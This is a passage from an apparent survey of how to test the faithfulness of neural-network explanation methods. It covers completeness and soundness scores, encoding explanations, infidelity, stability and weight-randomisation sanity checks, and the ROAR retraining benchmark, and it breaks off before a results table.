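Worst-case completeness = average over *x* of [ min over *a* of α(*x*, *a*) ]

Worst-case soundness = average over *x* of [ min over *a* of β(*x*, *a*) ]

An ordinary insertion test rewards a method for raising the predicted label's score as high as possible. Completeness and soundness together reward a method whose insertion scores stay close to the network's own probabilities for any label the user asks about.

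### The desk and the computer

The photograph that the network labels "desk" with probability 0.67 and "desktop computer" with probability 0.13 shows how the scores work. Gupta and colleagues compared three sets of heat maps for it. Two came from their own method, one with a strong penalty for masks that are not smooth and one with a weak penalty. The third came from a masking network by Phang and colleagues. Gupta and colleagues considered only these two labels and set both constants to zero.

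| | Own method, strong penalty | Own method, weak penalty | Phang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion, "desk" | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Insertion, "desktop computer" | 0.15 | 0.29 | about 0.08 |
| Completeness, "desk" | 0.97 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Completeness, "desktop computer" | 1 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Soundness, "desk" | 1 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Soundness, "desktop computer" | 0.89 | 0.44 | 1 |
| Worst-case completeness | 0.97 | 1 | 0.58 |
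| Worst-case soundness | 0.89 | 0.44 | 1 |

The insertion scores are rounded, so dividing them gives slightly different results, such as 0.13/0.15 = 0.87 instead of 0.89. The value of 0.08 follows from the completeness score of 0.58.

The weak penalty gives the highest completeness, but its mask for "desktop computer" has an insertion score of 0.29, more than twice the probability the network assigned to that label. This overclaiming lowers its soundness. Switching to the strong penalty lowers completeness by 0.03 and doubles soundness.

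However, a low soundness score doesn't always mean that a mask is misleading. The probabilities of all labels add up to 1, so hiding one object can raise the probability of another that is also in the picture. Gupta and colleagues show photographs of elephants and zebras in which the network is confident of only one animal. They present their method's separate mask for each animal as an advantage, but a convincing mask for the low-probability animal would get a low soundness score. They restrict their definition to images with a single correct label and leave the extension to several labels open.

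### Results on Imagenette

The main experiment used a ResNet50 and 1,000 images from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Gupta and colleagues find each mask by pasting the kept pixels onto random training images and adjusting the mask to raise the requested label's probability. One penalty keeps the mask small, and a total variation penalty, which grows with the differences between neighbouring mask values, keeps it smooth. They also smooth the mask by searching for a coarse 56 by 56 version and upsampling it to 224 by 224.

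They also scored two heat maps that ignore the network entirely: random numbers, and a blob in the centre of the image.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion | Worst-case completeness | Worst-case soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ⊙ Input | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| iGOS++ | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Dabkowski and Gal | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Fong and Vedaldi | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
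| Phang and colleagues | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Own method | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Own method, no upsampling | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Own method, weak smoothness penalty | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Own method, grey fill during the search | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Random map | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| Centred blob | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

Gupta and colleagues found that a random map beats their own method on deletion. They conclude that deletion gives little information on the datasets they tested, although they note that their method doesn't search for pixels whose removal destroys the label. On insertion, a centered blob equals their method because photographers tend to put the object in the middle.

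To check this, they cut each image from a corner of the original photograph. The blob's insertion score fell to 0.62, but their own method scored only 0.64. The new scores separated the two much better. Their method scored 0.76 for completeness and 0.84 for soundness, while the blob scored 0.50 and 0.54.

Soundness is not very informative without completeness. The random map has a soundness of 0.69, higher than Fong and Vedaldi's method, because a map that supports no label cannot support a wrong one. Its completeness of only 0.38 shows that it is a poor explanation.

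Removing the upsampling reduced soundness from 0.84 to 0.58, and weakening the smoothness penalty reduced it to 0.65. Both changes slightly improved insertion and completeness, so a researcher who looked only at those scores would have dropped the upsampling and the penalty. Researchers had previously justified smoothing on the grounds that it made masks look more natural, but the effect on soundness is a reason that does not depend on how masks look.

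Gupta and colleagues describe the resulting loss of completeness as small. That fits their results on Imagenette but not those on the full ImageNet with a smaller network, ResNet-18, where using both devices raised soundness from 0.19 to 0.75 and lowered completeness from 0.97 to 0.71, even though they checked only the two most probable labels.

Smoothing also leaves much of the problem unsolved on CIFAR-10. In a test over all ten labels with ε₂ = 0.1, worst-case soundness was 0.10 without the smoothing penalty and 0.19 with the strongest one. The lowest possible value is 0.10, which occurs when a mask makes a nearly impossible label look certain. Without the penalty, the search could therefore find such a mask for at least one wrong label on almost every image.

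### Why smoothness helps in a linear model

Gupta and colleagues also prove that a smoothness constraint can give soundness in a linear classifier. The classifier has *d* features, and the label *y* is +1 or −1. The input and weight vectors have length 1, and no entry of either exceeds 10/√*d*. The margin γ is the minimum, over the dataset, of *y* times the classifier's output, so it measures how clearly the contributions favour the right label.

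They shuffle the features into a random order and allow only masks that keep one unbroken run of features. Each of the following then holds with probability at least 1 − δ, up to constant factors in the lengths:

- **Completeness:** a run of length (1/γ²) log(1/δ) exists that gives the right label.
- **Soundness:** no run of length (1/γ²) log(*d*/δ) gives the wrong label.

The proof treats a run of shuffled features as a random sample of the contributions. The contributions favour the right label on average, so the chance that a sample of length *L* favours the wrong one shrinks exponentially with γ²*L*. There are also few runs to choose from. With 1,000 features, there are 901 runs of length 100 but more than 10¹³⁹ ways to choose 100 features freely. A free choice can pick the features that most favour the wrong label, but if the runs are long enough, probably none of them is misleading.

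The four-feature classifier from the start of this section is too small for the theorem to help. The run −2, +1 totals −1 and still supports "no".

Shuffling spreads the evidence evenly in this model, but the pixels of a second object in a real photograph lie next to each other, so a smooth mask can easily select them. The theorem also doesn't imply that a passing mask marks the most important features. The completeness half of the proof works for any run chosen in advance, so nearly every long run would pass.

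### One mask for every label

A method can get a high soundness score even if it explains only one label. The masking network by Phang and colleagues doesn't take the requested label as input, so it returns the same mask whichever label the user asks about. A mask that reveals a bird makes "bird" probable and "frog" improbable, which keeps the insertion score for "frog" low.

When Gupta and colleagues altered their own method to return the predicted label's mask for every label, soundness rose sharply and completeness did not fall. They call this "cheating", though they accept it can be unintentional. They test for it with a "best effort" check, which measures worst-case completeness over the labels the network did not choose, counting only those with a probability of at least 0.01. Both the network by Phang and colleagues and the altered version of Gupta and colleagues' method scored badly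 on this check.

When the network is nearly certain, the check can't detect the shortcut of returning one mask for every label. In the bird photograph, "bird" has a probability of at least 0.99, so there may be no other label that reaches 0.01, in which case a method that takes the shortcut isn't penalized.

The shortcut also shows that soundness is a property of the method, not of the individual explanation. The normal and altered versions return the same mask for the predicted label, but their soundness scores differ. A method can also look sound because its search is too weak to find a misleading mask that exists. In a stricter test, the tester would search for misleading masks, under the same limits on size and smoothness, instead of relying on the method to produce them.

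Gupta and colleagues add that the two scores do not replace other tests, such as whether two networks that compute the same function get the same explanation. They also warn against treating good scores as proof that a method is safe for high-risk uses. Both scores use insertion with grey pixels, so, like insertion, they depend on the baseline value. Gupta and colleagues assume that image networks usually keep working on masked images, but the measurements by Picard and colleagues in the previous section cast doubt on this.

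Most of the computation in the test goes into making a mask for every label. Each mask takes 2,000 steps with ten background images per step, so the network processes 20,000 masked images per mask. Testing 1,000 images with ten labels each therefore requires 200 million masked images. With ImageNet's 1,000 labels, a single image would require 20 million. A tester can reduce the computation by checking only the most probable labels. Users don't need this much computation, since they need masks only for the labels they ask about.

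### Masks that work as a code

The position of a mask can carry much more information when a second network learns to read it. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) studies methods that train two networks together. A selector receives the whole input and chooses a few features, and a predictor receives only those features and predicts the label. Training rewards the pair for accurate predictions and usually penalises or limits the number of features. This is meant to make the selector find the features that matter.

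On images of handwritten digits, one such method, L2X, reached 96.0% accuracy with a single pixel per image, compared with 97.8% for a network given all 784 pixels. One pixel contains almost no information about a digit, so the selector must have classified the digit itself and chosen a pixel position to stand for it. The predictor then only had to learn which position stood for which digit.

Jethani and colleagues prove that the training objective rewards encoding the label in the choice of features. If the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as labels, and every extra feature adds to the penalty, then the best solution selects at most one feature. When the label is uncertain, different selections can encode different probabilities.

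To expose the code, they used EVAL-X, a separate evaluator network that could not learn what L2X's positions meant because it was trained on randomly masked inputs. Its accuracy on L2X's pixels was 11.4%, close to guessing among ten digits. Accuracy for a similar method, INVASE, fell from 93.1% to 50.3%. Their own alternative, REAL-X, trains its predictor on random masks to prevent a code, and its accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 86.7%.

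Completeness and soundness scores would probably not reveal this problem if the tester computed them with L2X's own predictor. L2X makes one selection per image, whatever label the user asks about. For an image of a 7, the position of the selected pixel would make "7" probable and every other digit improbable, so L2X could do well on both scores. Scoring the pixel with an ordinary digit classifier would reveal the problem, because that classifier never learned to infer the digit from the selected pixel's position.

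A jointly trained selector can also leave out a feature that determines which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting death in patients with chest pain. If the level of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, a heart scan is the most informative evidence. If it is normal, a chest X-ray may be. The selector can choose the right image and leave out troponin, because the choice of image already reveals the troponin result. In three artificial datasets with such a switching feature, REAL-X selected it every time, L2X 24–62% of the time, and INVASE 38–47% of the time.

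### A definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turn these examples into a general definition. An explanation gives its reader both the values of the selected features and the fact that the method selected them. It is encoding if, for some explanations that actually occur, the fact of selection says something about the label that the values do not. For selected features *v* with values **a**, this means:

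*P*(label | values **a**, the method selected *v*) ≠ *P*(label | values **a**)

In one of their examples, a method explains a diagnosis by showing the patient's height when pneumonia is likely and hair colour when a cold is likely. Neither feature is evidence for or against pneumonia, but anyone who knows the rule can infer the diagnosis from which feature is shown.

The same work illustrates the definition with a small model of three fair coins, *A*, *B* and *C*, each showing 0 or 1. If *C* is 1, the label equals *A* with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the opposite value. If *C* is 0, the label depends on *B* in the same way. An explanation shows *A* when *C* is 1 and *B* when *C* is 0, but never shows *C*.

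Suppose the explanation shows that *A* is 1. Given only that value, the label is 1 with probability 0.7, the average of 0.9 when *C* is 1 and 0.5 when *C* is 0. But the choice of *A* reveals that *C* is 1, which raises the probability to 0.9. The explanation therefore encodes, even though it always shows the coin the label depends on. Showing *C* as well would remove the problem.

The definition applies to explanations of a dataset, where the label is the recorded one, and to explanations of a network, where Puli and colleagues take the label from the network's output. The second case is the one that matters for faithfulness.

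### Scoring and evading the code

EVAL-X can rank an explanation that encodes above one that doesn't. Puli and colleagues prove that the explanation with the highest possible EVAL-X score never encodes, if the evaluator's probabilities are correct. But an explanation limited to a few features may be unable to reach that score. In the coin model, the explanation that always shows *C* doesn't encode and has an average log-probability of −0.69. The encoding explanation scores better, at −0.44.

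REAL-X, which Jethani and colleagues designed to avoid encoding, had this problem. Puli and colleagues tested it on images made of four patches: two photographs, each of a cat or a dog, and two patches of colour. The colour determined which photograph decided the label. When REAL-X could select only one patch, it left out the colour on every image in the dataset.

Their own score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty:

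STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × φ

Here α is the strength of the penalty and φ is the extra information the selection carries about the label, which is zero only if the explanation doesn't encode. In the coin model, φ is about 0.10. With α = 20, the value used in their experiments, the encoding explanation's score drops from −0.44 to about −2.5, well below −0.69.

They prove that for any encoding explanation and any non-encoding one, a large enough α ranks the non-encoding one higher, but they don't provide one α that works for every pair. With α = 20, an encoding explanation with an EVAL-X score of −0.40 and a φ of 0.01 would get −0.60 and still score higher than the one that always shows *C*. A large α also magnifies estimation errors in φ, which limits how far a tester can raise it.

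It is also debatable whether that order is always right. Always showing *C* hides nothing, but *C* alone gives no information about the label. A user might prefer the explanation that shows the relevant coin, even though it leaves out why the coin is relevant.

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, built explanations to evade EVAL-X. They selected the words in a film review that were most typical, in the training data, of the label a network predicted for it, and used no other information about the network. The evaluator's accuracy was 83.7% with ten words and 92.4% with 100, compared with the network's 92.5%. Both are within the ten-point drop they allowed before counting an explanation as encoded. When they could query the evaluator directly, a single well-chosen word was enough to evade it.

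This doesn't contradict the theorem about the best EVAL-X score. That theorem concerns the probabilities a perfect evaluator gives, while Hsia and colleagues measured how often a real evaluator put the labels in the right order. An explanation can score well on that measure without giving the right probabilities. The words it selects may also be real evidence about the review, but the procedure doesn't test whether the network used them.

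In a separate experiment, Hsia and colleagues changed the network and kept the explanations the same. They trained a detector to recognise whether a text was complete, contained only the selected words, or contained only the remaining words. They used it to change the network's output on partial texts so that the masking scores were as good as possible, while leaving the output on complete texts the same. On film reviews, comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89 for attention weights and from 0.01 to 0.65 for random words, with no change in the network's accuracy on complete reviews. No ordinary network contains such a detector, but the experiment shows that masked texts are easy to recognise and that a masking score may not measure anything about how a network processes complete ones.

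### Encoding without a trained selector

Language models can produce encoding explanations when they explain their predictions by selecting words. Puli and colleagues gave Llama 3 short reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", followed either by "That is it" or by an instruction to swap the two adjectives. They asked for the sentiment about the film and for all the words that the selection depended on. In more than 70% of cases, the model selected the adjective that described the film but left out the second sentence, which determined which adjective applied. The STRIPE-X score was −2.78, well below the −0.69 that any non-encoding explanation would reach. The score was calculated on the five most common selections for one artificial kind of review, so it doesn't measure how often the problem occurs in ordinary text.

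Standard heat maps can encode too, without being trained to. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2024), in *Saliency Methods are Encoders*, tested 12 methods on small logic puzzles built from AND, OR and XOR operations, with some inputs that never affect the answer. They could list every valid way to reach each answer, and focused on 233 networks that solved every test puzzle. All 12 methods sometimes ranked a necessary input below an irrelevant one.

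They then hid the low-scoring inputs and trained new networks on what remained. These networks were more accurate than the visible inputs should logically have allowed. For AND and OR, good guessing could explain most of the difference, since an AND with two hidden inputs is probably false. For XOR, a large gap remained.

A more direct check compared puzzles in which the relevant inputs looked the same after masking. The new networks sometimes gave two such puzzles different answers, both correct, so the information had to come from the irrelevant inputs, including which of them were hidden. Integrated Gradients and four other methods rarely showed this effect on the simpler puzzles. On the hardest ones, which combined XOR with four possible values per input, every method showed it consistently.

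Schwenke and Atzmueller don't know why this happens. Part of the reason is probably that every heat map depends on the whole input, so its ranking can reflect features that it places low or leaves out. A new network can learn to detect such a pattern from thousands of examples, but a person looking at one heat map probably can't, and is more likely to be misled by what is missing, such as the troponin result or the sentence that swaps the adjectives.

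## Checks on additivity, stability and dependence on the weights

We can check some properties of a faithful explanation without knowing which pixels it should highlight. Its scores should agree with how the network's output changes. The explanation should stay much the same when the input changes slightly, and it should change when random numbers replace the network's weights. A method that fails one of these checks is often bad, but an unfaithful method can pass them.

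### Scores that add up to the output

Many attribution methods treat the output as a total and divide it among the features. Their scores then have the sum-to-output property:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = *f*(input) − *f*(baseline)

If a network gives a loan applicant a 0.6 probability of approval and a baseline applicant 0.2, additivity requires the feature scores to add up to the difference, 0.4. Some methods use a set of baseline inputs, such as the training data, and subtract the average output over that set. Integrated Gradients satisfies additivity, as does SHAP, which averages each feature's effect over different combinations of the other features.

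Sarpong and Commey note that the property is a theorem about such a method, so it holds for any network and dataset. Checking Integrated Gradients for it only shows whether the software computed the integral accurately. The software approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps, so if the scores do not add up to the total, it probably needs more steps. Passing the check is no evidence of faithfulness, because a method that assigned the whole 0.4 to the applicant's postcode would also pass.

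Failing the additivity check also proves little. Plain gradients fail it because they measure how fast the output changes with each feature, rather than how much each feature contributed to a total.

### Infidelity

Infidelity tests the scores against many changes to the input. The tester changes some features at random, uses their scores to predict the change in output, and runs the network to get the actual change:

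Infidelity = average of (predicted change − observed change)²

Lower infidelity is better. The linear model from the section on masking tests computes 3*x*₁ + 2*x*₂. On the input (1, 1), setting the first feature, the second or both to zero lowers the output by 3, 2 and 5, respectively. Scores of 3 and 2 predict all three changes, so their infidelity is 0. Scores of 5 and 0 also add up to the output, but they predict falls of 5, 0 and 5, so their infidelity is (4 + 4 + 0)/3, or about 2.7.

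When features interact, the two checks can favour different scores. Take the earlier example of a function that returns the larger of two values, both equal to 1. The output falls by 1 if the tester removes both values and otherwise stays the same. Scores of a half each add up to the output and have an infidelity of 1/6. Scores of a third each do not add up to the output, but their infidelity is 1/9, the lowest possible. If the tester always removes both values together, the scores of a half do better, with an infidelity of 0. The choice of changes therefore matters as much as the choice of baseline value does in a masking test.

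Large changes also produce strange inputs, as masking does. Tiny changes avoid this, but they favour the gradient by definition, because the gradient is the best linear prediction of their effect.

Xu-Darme, Benois-Pineau and colleagues (2023), in *On the stability, correctness and plausibility of visual explanation methods*, used a variant of infidelity that averages the absolute gap instead of its square. They tested a ResNet50 on 50 photographs, changing each by no more than the equivalent of turning about one pixel from white to black. A fake heat map, equal to 1 nearly everywhere whatever the image, had an average error of 1.55, compared with 0.18 for the worst real method. However, a fixed blob in the centre of the image also scored 0.18. A map of zeros predicts no change, so it would do well whenever the changes to the image are too small to affect the output.

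Infidelity is also hard to compare between networks. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) suggests that random weights make a network's function less smooth, which makes its gradients noisier and raises infidelity. If so, a high score may reflect the network's lack of smoothness rather than a poor explanation method.

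### What additive scores cannot tell a user

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a large family of methods, we cannot safely infer from a positive score that raising the feature would raise the output, or from a score of zero that the feature has no effect. People often make both inferences. The paper cites a study of clinical trials in which researchers concluded from near-zero Shapley values (the quantities SHAP estimates) that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the treatment's measured benefit.

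The theorem covers every method that has both the sum-to-output property and linearity. Linearity means that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.

The problem appears even in a model with one feature. Suppose that feature is a credit score, scaled so that the baseline is 0 and the applicant is at 1. Two models both give an approval probability of 0.2 at 0 and 0.6 at 1, so the sum-to-output property forces the attribution to be 0.4 in both. At 1, the probability is still rising in the first model, but in the second it has already peaked and is falling. A higher credit score would therefore help the applicant under the first model and hurt under the second, but the explanations are identical. Linearity extends the example to models with many features,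 because each feature's function can be built separately.

The general result needs two assumptions:

- The feature can vary around its current value, and at least some of the baseline lies outside the range the user is asking about.
- The class of models is rich enough to contain functions that behave in any way the user might ask about inside that range and follow straight-line pieces outside it. Ordinary networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

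Now take any rule for deciding, from the attribution alone, whether the output rises or falls with the feature. Let *p* be the rule's lowest probability of being right over all the models that rise in a given way, and *q* its lowest probability over all those that fall in a given way. Then:

*p* + *q* ≤ 1

A coin flip achieves 0.5 and 0.5, so no rule beats guessing in the worst case. The same limit applies to deciding whether the output responds to a feature at all. Conversely, two models can behave identically around an input and still get different scores.

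This is a worst-case result, but Bilodeau and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that real training also produces networks for which the scores are uninformative. For a simple family of curves, *ax*ⁿ − *x* with *a* drawn at random, they prove that the sign of the score is wrong between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, and found the true answers by changing one feature at a time and observing the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a simple linear model around the input) did much better on some of the five tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on the three image datasets.

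The image result needs some care, because the experiment treated single pixels as features. People usually use a heat map to find regions, and a method could be useless for judging individual pixels and still mark the right region.

Attribution methods still generally recover the behaviour of a linear model. For small enough changes, the gradient reliably separates features that affect the output from features that barely do. A user can also skip the attribution and query the network repeatedly. Suppose the output never changes faster than the feature, and the user wants to know whether a 5% change in one feature can move the output by 1%. By Bilodeau and colleagues' formula, five random queries detect such an effect over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, reaching roughly 20,000 for ten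 features.

Sarpong and Commey misdescribe the theorem as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. Integrated Gradients and SHAP satisfy both of the theorem's properties. They correctly divide up the difference from the baseline, and the mistake is to use that division to predict the effect of a nearby change.

### Stability under small changes

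Stability checks start from the idea that similar inputs should have similar explanations. A common measure takes the largest value, over all images within a small distance of the original, of this ratio:

Instability = (distance between the two explanations) / (distance between the two images)

A high value can mean that the explanation depends on noise too faint to see, or that the network's output changes abruptly near the image, in which case a faithful explanation should change too. Halving every score in a heat map halves the measure, so testers need to put maps on the same scale before they compare methods.

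Testers usually estimate the maximum from a sample of nearby images, which can miss the image that produces it. Xu-Darme and colleagues sampled 50 random nearby images per photograph and found an average instability of 0.64 for plain gradient maps. When they instead searched for nearby images that lowered the network's output, the average rose to 10.51.

Both fake maps, the nearly uniform one and the central blob, scored a perfect 0 for instability because they never change. Stability alone is therefore not evidence of faithfulness. Xu-Darme and colleagues propose a measure that takes the network into account. They use the explanations of two nearby images to make separate predictions of the network's output halfway between the images, and penalise disagreement between the predictions. The nearly uniform map then scored 3.70, far worse than any real method, but the blob scored 0.61, almost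 the same as FEM, a real method, at 0.59.

Another way to catch constant maps is to require change as well as stability. In *COSE*, Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023) make everyday changes to images, such as flipping them or adjusting the contrast. After the tester reverses any flip, the heat map should stay the same if the prediction does (consistency) and change if the prediction changes (sensitivity). They also save copies of the network during training and expect the map to differ when an earlier copy makes a different prediction. The final score is the harmonic mean of consistency and sensitivity, which is low if either is low. For example, a consistency of 0.9 and a sensitivity of 0.3 give 0.45, and a constant map gets 0.

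Daroya and colleagues compared seven methods on five datasets. Grad-CAM, which combines a late layer's activity with its gradients, did best overall, but its maps varied too little on datasets with very similar classes. All seven methods had higher average scores on transformers than on convolutional networks.

The score still relies on the network's predictions as evidence of its reasoning. A network might recognise a bird by its colour in one photograph and by its shape after the contrast is changed. A faithful map would then change too, and its score would fall. A method could also score fairly well by marking bright pixels for half of the labels and dark pixels for the other half, even though this doesn't show how the network chose the label. The saved copies also add work, since someone who has only the finished network would have to train it again to get them.

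One variant of the stability check is clearly extrinsic. As Daroya and colleagues describe it, Fel and colleagues train several networks on different parts of a dataset and compare the explanations from networks that saw an image in training with those from networks that did not. The explanations should match, though a constant map passes this check too. Each split of the data needs a newly trained network, and a mismatch is ambiguous because the networks may have learned different things.

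### Randomising the weights

Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so an explanation that stays the same without them cannot describe what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this into a test:

1. Make a heat map with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers and make the map again.
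3. Continue down through the layers until the whole network is random, making a new map each time.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

They also randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact. For Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, they randomised 17 blocks of layers in turn.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the weight-randomization test. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back from the output to the image, failed both alone and combined with Grad-CAM. The maps from both versions hardly changed even when all the network's weights were random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp transitions in an image without using a neural network.

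The results for Gradient ⊙ Input and Integrated Gradients depended on how Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity. When they kept the signs of the scores, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers, but when they ignored the signs, it stayed high and the outline of the bird in the photograph remained visible. This difference arises because both methods multiply by the input. For an input of (10, 1) and gradients of 2 and 3, the scores are 20 and 3. With random gradients of −1 and 0.5, they are −10 and 0.5, so the first score changes sign but is still much larger in magnitude than the second.

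Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, replied that the method passes if the tester keeps the signs of the attributions. They are right about the numbers, but a user who sees only a bright outline of a bird would still have trouble telling a trained network from a random one.

### Training on random labels

In a separate test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. Such a network has memorised its training set and can only guess on new images. They then compared its heat maps with those of a normally trained network on the same test images. An explanation that is the same for both networks cannot describe the relationship between images and labels. For example, if a heat map for a CT scan did not change when the network was trained on randomly assigned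 diagnoses, it would explain nothing about the diagnosis.

The label test used handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing. The maps from plain gradients and SmoothGrad changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as positive evidence, and Integrated Gradients and Gradient ⊙ Input still showed its shape, although many signs had changed. Unlike the weight test, this test is extrinsic, because each combination of network and dataset needs another full round of training. Passing it shows only that the labels affect the explanation, not that the explanation describes their effect correctly.

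### Why noise passes and faithful maps can fail

The weight test rewards any kind of change, including random change. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show this for SSIM, a popular measure of the similarity between two images. One of its factors is:

(2 × covariance + *C*) / (variance of map A + variance of map B + *C*)

Here *C* is a small constant. If a method returns fresh random noise each time, the covariance is about zero and so is the similarity. With variances of 0.05 and a *C* of 0.001, this factor is about 0.01. Pure noise therefore scores close to the best possible, and methods with noisy maps, such as plain gradients, gain an advantage unrelated to faithfulness.

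Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should sometimes change little when weights are randomised. Randomising only the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't either, so a faithful explanation will score it near zero both before and after randomisation. Strong signals also tend to persist. Suppose one group of units is ten times as active as another of equal size. By their theorem, the chance that random weights let the weaker group contribute more to the next unit's positive output is at most about 3%.

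Some networks have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer unchanged. In a ResNet-34, randomising one late layer left the network's scores for the 1,000 classes strongly correlated with the original ones. The heat map barely changed, which was correct because the network's behaviour had barely changed either.

These arguments explain why a faithful map might change only partly, but not why Guided Backpropagation's maps changed so little when every layer was random. Only the trained network's architecture remained in that case, and Adebayo and colleagues show that even a single layer of random filters can produce maps that mark edges.

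The two kinds of evidence about Guided Backpropagation conflict. Binder and colleagues covered the highest-scoring regions of 1,000 ImageNet images with blurred patches and found that Guided Backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients, Gradient ⊙ Input and Integrated Gradients, all of which do better on the weight test. They accept that the covering test is imperfect too. Edges often lie on the object, so a map of edges could do well on the covering test without describing the network, just as a centred blob did well on insertion.

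A method can also fail the test because of the task. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, summarises an objection by Yona and Greenfeld that a failed test may show only that the particular network and task together produce maps that look like explanations, not that the method ignores the weights in general. On handwritten digits, for example, any method that multiplies by the input gives the black background a score of zero, so the digit always stands out.

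Binder and colleagues conclude that the test should be used only to check whether randomisation affects the explanation. They advise against using it to rank methods that pass, because beyond some point more change in the explanation may just mean more noise.

### Thresholds and revised tests

Using the weight test as pass or fail requires a threshold, which Adebayo and colleagues did not set. *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (Sriram and Conati, 2023) counts two maps as different if their SSIM is below 0.99. This value comes from a study in which people rated image quality, so it marks the point where people begin to see a difference, not where the network has changed in an important way.

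For a single image, the test requires the map to change for every layer randomised. For a whole dataset, it requires only an average change of 0.01 across layers. If randomising one layer out of ten lowers the SSIM from 1 to 0.8 and randomising any of the others has no effect, the average change is 0.02, so the method passes even though its explanation does not depend on nine of the ten layers.

Researchers also still read too much into a pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents an image classifier that produces its own heat maps. It reports that the maps change greatly when the weights are randomized, and takes this as a sign that they mark the regions the model uses. The result does rule out maps that ignore the weights, but maps of random noise would have differed just as much.

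Hedström and colleagues proposed two revised versions of MPRT in *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023) and developed them further in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). Smooth MPRT uses repeated sampling to reduce the effect of noise on the result. Efficient MPRT replaces the similarity measure with a measure of how much more complex the explanation becomes when the whole network is randomised at once. The researchers report that both versions gave more reliable results than the original test.

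Efficient MPRT addresses the objection about noise. A method that always returns noise, or always returns the same map, has equally complex maps before and after randomisation, so it shows no rise in complexity and gets no credit. The test also needs only one randomised network, whereas the original test needed 17 on Inception v3, and Smooth MPRT requires extra computation for sampling. But Efficient MPRT assumes that a trained network should have simpler explanations than a random one. If a trained network bases its decision on many scattered details, a faithful map will already be complex before randomisation, leaving less room for complexity to rise.

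## Removing features and retraining the network

The original network's accuracy may drop on masked images simply because it wasn't trained on images like them. Training a new network on masked images removes this problem. If the new network still performs poorly, the missing pixels probably held information that the remaining ones lack. This requires a new round of training for each explanation method and each amount of masking.

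### How ROAR works

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced the best-known retraining test, ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It has these steps:

1. Train a network in the usual way and use it to make a heat map for every image in the training set and the test set.
2. In every image, replace the top-ranked share of pixels, such as 10%, with the average colour.
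3. Train a new network of the same design, starting from random weights, on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
5. Repeat with larger shares, and compare the results with those from removing random pixels.

A good heat map should give a low accuracy, because removing its top-ranked pixels should remove the information needed for the label.

Hooker and colleagues used three sets of photographs: ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food-101 (dishes). They tested 18 ways of ranking pixels, removing the top-ranked pixels in one set of tests and keeping only those in another. Each test was run at five levels, from 10% to 90% of the pixels. This produced 540 altered datasets. Because results vary between training runs, they trained five networks on each dataset, or 2,700 in total.

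The heat maps also take a lot of computation, because ROAR requires them for the whole training set, while a masking test requires them only for some test images. One of the methods averages Integrated Gradients over 15 noisy copies of each image, with 25 steps per copy, so it computes 375 gradients per image. For ImageNet's 1.33 million training and test images, the total is about 500 million gradients.

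Few groups have enough computing power for this retraining. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compares eight methods at five shares of removed features, with three training runs each, for a total of 120 networks. It uses the small CIFAR-10 images because ImageNet would have taken too much computation.

Hooker and colleagues justify the extra computation of retraining with a test on random pixels. Their ImageNet network had an accuracy of 76.7% on complete images. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but networks trained on such images reached 63.5%. The remaining 10% of the pixels therefore still held most of the information needed to predict the labels, so most of the original network's drop in accuracy must have had a cause other than lost information.

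### Popular methods and the random ranking

The table gives the retrained networks' accuracy, in per cent, on two of the datasets. In every column, a tenth of the pixels remain. Lower accuracy is better when the top-ranked pixels are removed, and higher is better when they are kept.

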